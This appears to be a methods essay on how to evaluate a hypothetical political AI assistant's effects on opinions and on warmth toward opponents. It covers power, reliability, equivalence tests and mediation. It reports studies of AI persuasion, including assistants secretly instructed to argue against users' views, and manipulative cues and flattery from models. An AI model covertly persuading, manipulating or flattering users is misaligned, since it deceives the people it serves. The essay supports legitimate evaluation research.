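Asking users to judge their opponents' morals, as well as rate them on the thermometer, shows whether a result depends on the thermometer. People who already rate their opponents at 0 can't go lower, but they may become more inclined to call them dishonest. Thermometer ratings may also reflect only irritation, as they perhaps did with Hruschka and Appel's blunt bot.

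**Perceived positions.** All participants rate the same three statements, so the evaluator can compare people's guesses with each group's real average. The comparison shows whether Juniper corrected a false belief about opponents or created one. (The participants need to resemble the wider population, or the real averages will be off too.)

People's behavior and their stated opinions can respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second study, the conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. In the first, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05).

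With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The evidence about information is stronger. Conversations from which people said they learned more had larger effects on support (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). The effects on support also came mainly from people who had not supported the petition before, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who had.

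The petition experiments compare opinions with actions, and feelings toward opponents may relate to actions differently. Still, the experiments are a good reason to offer Juniper's users a real choice rather than infer their behavior from a warmth rating. For comparison, a random half of the participants get an offer to chat with someone from their own side instead of the other side.

**Follow-up.** A month later, participants answer the same questions in what looks like an unrelated survey, as in Walter's and Kim's experiments. The survey has to cover both primary outcomes to show whether one effect outlasts the other.

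Before collecting any data, the evaluator also publishes a plan naming the outcomes that will decide the result. This step, called *preregistration*, lets readers tell which results the researchers were looking for. For Juniper, the deciding outcomes are movement toward the user's own side and warmth toward the outgroup. Everything else in the table is secondary. Kim and colleagues preregistered their experiment and tested feelings, perceived positions and participants' own positions as separate outcomes. In the plan for *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), another version of their paper on debating an AI, Zhu and colleagues ranked the difference in feelings toward allies and opponents first and empathy second.

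### Choosing the comparison

An effect is always a difference from something, and researchers have compared AI conversations with very different things.

| Comparison group | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The effect of the whole experience, including talking to an assistant at all |
| Nonpolitical chat with the same assistant | The effect of discussing politics with it |
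| Text with the same information | Whether conversation adds anything to reading |
| Web search | Whether the assistant does better or worse than a likely alternative |
| The same assistant with different instructions | The effect of the instructions |

Akbulut and colleagues' cards were as one-sided as the model's arguments. They are a sensible comparison for testing whether the model is more manipulative than the cards, but they can hide harm that both cause. If the cards and the model each made people three points colder toward their opponents, the measured effect would be zero. Walter's control bot, which affirmed users' views on Ukraine, caused a similar problem.

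*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that spoke for Chinese international students in discussions among Japanese students. The comparison group read the same information as a document. Most measures improved over time in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The study had no untreated group, so nobody can tell whether the information helped or whether people answered more favorably the second time.

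Juniper's evaluation uses two control groups, one that chats with Juniper about house plants and one that has no conversation. If the house-plant group becomes warmer toward opponents than the no-conversation group, a pleasant chat is enough to improve the ratings, even without any discussion of politics.

Some evidence suggests that this won't happen. In the Space Invaders experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues found almost identical warmth toward Republicans after the game and after the chat about cats and dogs (d = −0.01). But each group had only about 225 people, so a three-point difference could have gone unnoticed. A difference that size is too large to ignore because the political conversation itself may have an effect of only two or three points.

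### How many people each group needs

*Power* is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 from the 80% power, SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and *shift* is the smallest effect worth detecting. Thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 in Hruschka and Appel's second experiment and between 18.5 and 22.3 in the Space Invaders experiment, so 24 is a cautious choice. To detect a two-point shift in warmth, the evaluator needs

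n = 2 × 7.85 × 24² / 2² ≈ 2,260 people per group.

Asking the same question before the conversation makes this much cheaper. Most of the spread in people's ratings was there before they met Juniper, and the evaluator can remove the predictable part. If the first and second ratings correlate at r in the absence of any treatment, the evaluator needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With r = 0.8,

n = 2,260 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 810 people per group.

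Detecting opinion change takes far fewer people than detecting a change in warmth, because persuasion effects are often large. Suppose an assistant shifts opinions by 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect that, even without a prior rating. With the same design, an effect on warmth would have to reach 9.5 points to have the same chance of detection, and most effects on warmth in AI experiments have been smaller. An evaluator who plans only for the opinion result will therefore often find that opinions changed and feelings didn't, even if the conversation did affect feelings.

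The follow-up needs even more people. Ratings a month apart might correlate at 0.7 instead of 0.8, which would raise the requirement to about 1,150 per group. If a quarter of participants don't come back, the evaluator has to start with about 1,540 per group.

Effects on behavioral choices are even harder to detect. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiment, the political bot raised the share of people who chose a real conversation with an opponent from 61% to 67%. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time requires about 1,000 people per group. Their groups had about 535 people each, so an identical study would miss such a difference nearly half the time. Only half of Juniper's participants are offered a conversation with an opponent, so even 1,540 people per group would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

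### When one instrument is noisier

People who have not changed their minds still give slightly different answers when a survey repeats a question. An instrument's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being random error. Random error widens the spread of scores, and since effect size d divides by that spread, it makes d smaller:

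observed d = true d × √reliability

With a true d of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.6, the observed d is 0.30 × √0.6 ≈ 0.23.

Differences in reliability matter when an evaluator compares outcomes. Suppose a conversation has a true effect of 0.16 on both opinion and warmth. The evaluator measures opinion with the average of three statements, which has a reliability of 0.9, and warmth with a single item, which has a reliability of 0.6.

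| Outcome | True d | Reliability | Expected observed d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Warmth | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

With 400 people per group, an observed effect must be at least about 0.14 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The evaluator would typically report that the conversation changed opinions but not feelings, even though it changed both equally.

Averaging several items raises reliability. If one item has a reliability of r, the average of k similar items has a reliability of

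k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so three warmth items with a reliability of 0.6 each would reach about 0.82 together. The evaluator could ask how warm, how friendly and how favorable people feel toward the group.

The evaluator should also report effects in points, because random error makes a two-point difference harder to detect but doesn't shrink it on average. Neither remedy helps with a measure that is consistent but slow to respond to change, as a question about ending friendships may be.

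### Showing that feelings did not change

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that nothing happened or that the study was too small to tell. An *equivalence test* distinguishes between the two. Before collecting data, the evaluator decides which effects would be too small to matter, say anything under two points of warmth in either direction. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2, the evaluator can conclude that the effect was negligible. (The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.)

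The table shows how this would work with four invented results for Juniper, in points.

| Effect on opinion (90% interval) | Effect on warmth (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +5.0 to +8.0 | −0.9 to +1.5 | Opinions changed, and warmth changed by less than two points |
| +5.0 to +8.0 | −3.1 to +3.7 | Opinions changed, and the effect on warmth is unclear |
| −1.2 to +1.0 | −5.1 to −2.7 | Users grew colder with little or no change in opinion |
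| −3.5 to +3.1 | −3.3 to +3.5 | Both effects are unclear |

An ordinary significance test does not distinguish between the first two rows. If Juniper had no effect on warmth and prior ratings correlated at 0.8, the evaluator would need about 890 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

Luettgau and colleagues' study shows how easily a test for "no difference" can go wrong. They decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and +0.05 were negligible. The estimated difference between chatbots and web search in their effect on political knowledge was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They took this as support for "no difference" because the interval enclosed the negligible range, but the range has to enclose the interval. Their data are compatible with no difference and also with a difference of 0.13, half the estimated effect of doing the research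 at all (0.26). Chatbots may work "as effectively" as search, as the title claims, but the study was too imprecise to show this by its own standard.

The two-point margin for Juniper is a judgment, and a company with an interest in the result shouldn't make it alone. Even a one-point effect might do damage if an assistant has millions of users, but halving the margin to one point would require four times as many participants.

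### Comparing the effects and counting the tests

Even a clear effect on opinion and an unclear one on warmth don't show that the effects differ. Suppose the effect on opinion is d = 0.20 and the effect on warmth is d = 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.07. Only the first is statistically significant. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.07² + 0.07² − 2 × r × 0.07 × 0.07)

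where r is the correlation between the two outcomes among people in the same group. If r is 0.3, this comes to 0.083. The difference of 0.10 then has a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26, so the effects could well be the same size.

This comparison also has a weakness, because d depends on each instrument's reliability. Comparing two versions of Juniper avoids the problem, since the evaluator uses the same instruments for both. If one version is blunt and the other considerate, the evaluator can test whether their effects on warmth differ and whether their effects on opinion are equivalent. Hruschka and Appel found something close to this pattern with their blunt and listening bots, but they did not run an equivalence test on opinion.

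Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. Juniper's questionnaire yields at least eight results, counting both groups of people where participants rate both. If Juniper had no effect on anything and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. *Holm's method* is a simple correction. With two primary outcomes, the smaller p-value has to be below 0.025, and if it is, the other has to be below 0.05. This raises the number of people needed to detect a two-point shift from about 810 per group to about 990.

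The correction for multiple comparisons applies when evaluators would report an effect if either outcome changed. They don't need it to show both that opinion changed and that warmth stayed within two points, because both tests have to succeed. Effects on secondary outcomes are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment unless they remain significant after a correction of their own.

### Why mediation analysis can't settle the cause

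Suppose Juniper makes people's opinions more moderate and also makes them warmer toward their opponents. The company may want to know whether the first change caused the second. Researchers often turn to *mediation analysis*, which in its standard form has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the conversation changed opinion.
2. Among people in the same group, estimate how much extra warmth goes with each extra point of opinion change.
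3. Multiply the two numbers, and call the result the part of the warmth effect that opinion change explains.

The problem with the second step is that the evaluator randomly assigned only the conversations, not who would change their mind. People who changed their minds may differ from the rest in ways that also affect warmth.

Imagine that half of Juniper's users trust it and half don't. Those who trust it find its facts convincing and move 10 points on immigration. They also like how courteously it describes their opponents and become 4 points warmer toward them. The users who don't trust it and the control group don't change on either measure. The average effects are 5 points of opinion and 2 points of warmth. Each point of opinion change goes with 0.4 points of warmth, and 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the analysis attributes the entire effect on warmth to opinion change. But the facts changed opinions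 and the courtesy changed feelings, and neither change caused the other.

Real studies have the same ambiguity. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that each additional point of accuracy in people's beliefs about the other party, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 2.5 points more warmth after the conversation. They controlled for people's starting accuracy and warmth, but enjoying the bot's company may have led participants both to believe it more readily and to like its party more.

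Statistical adjustment for trust would help only if the evaluator measured trust well and nothing else affected both outcomes. A better approach is to randomize more of the conversation. The company could build four versions of Juniper, with or without policy arguments and with a blunt or a considerate manner. If the arguments change opinions while warmth stays within the equivalence margin, that is evidence against the idea that opinion change produces warmth. If they change both, the question remains open, because reading an opponent's reasons might make someone warmer whether or not their own opinion changes.

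### Months of ordinary use

In most experiments so far, researchers told a bot what to do, told people what to talk about and paid them to talk for a few minutes. Ordinary users choose their own topics and return for months to an assistant that may remember them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions much closer to ordinary use.

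They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences to the new one. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people continued for another eight. The researchers secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against their view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the assistant without these instructions, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

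The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the one open conversation. The main reason seems to be that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057, which is still small. The assistant could raise the subject only briefly, at most once in a relevant session.

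Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion. That is convincing for a company covertly pushing one policy. It is less clear for people who often discuss politics with an assistant, or for flattery, which can occur in a conversation about anything. The result also concerns opinions, and the abstract mentions no result for feelings toward political opponents. Over eight weeks, an assistant's manner toward people might matter more than its arguments about basic income, or it might matter just as little because politics seldom comes up.

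Adding a feeling thermometer to a study like this would cost very little. The effect on opinion had a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations. If warmth could be estimated as precisely, the same number of participants would be enough to detect a shift of about 1.2 points.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with changes in affective polarization and in issue positions as primary outcomes. Participants would have free access to an ordinary assistant, access to one instructed to present several perspectives, or no access to the study's assistant. The proposal gives no start date.

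The proposal's planned sample is 600 to 900 people, or 200 to 300 per group. Even if ratings six months apart correlated at 0.8, which is optimistic, the smallest shift in warmth that could be reliably detected with groups of this size would be about 3.3 to 4 points. People in the group without access could also use other AI tools, which would make the groups more alike, a problem acknowledged in the proposal. As daily AI use becomes more common, a six-month comparison between two versions of an assistant will be easier to maintain than a comparison with no AI.

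In a long study, the evaluator also has to compare the groups as assigned, rather than heavy users with light ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments made no detectable difference to loneliness, time spent with other people or dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of these outcomes, but lonely people may have used it more. Similarly, people who spend more time discussing politics with Juniper may have been angrier partisans to begin with.

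A result from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Immigration may also not be the issue that divides people elsewhere.

Results also go out of date. Many of the experiments that measured feelings used GPT-4o or its smaller version, and a newer assistant may argue better or flatter more. Testing each new model on simulated users would be quicker, but Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than with real people, and simulated users have no real relationships that hostility could damage. A company could instead assign some consenting users to the old version and others to the new one for a few months, and send both groups the same short survey. This would fit OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release, as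 long as the monitoring included asking people how they feel, because chat logs alone can't show how they feel.
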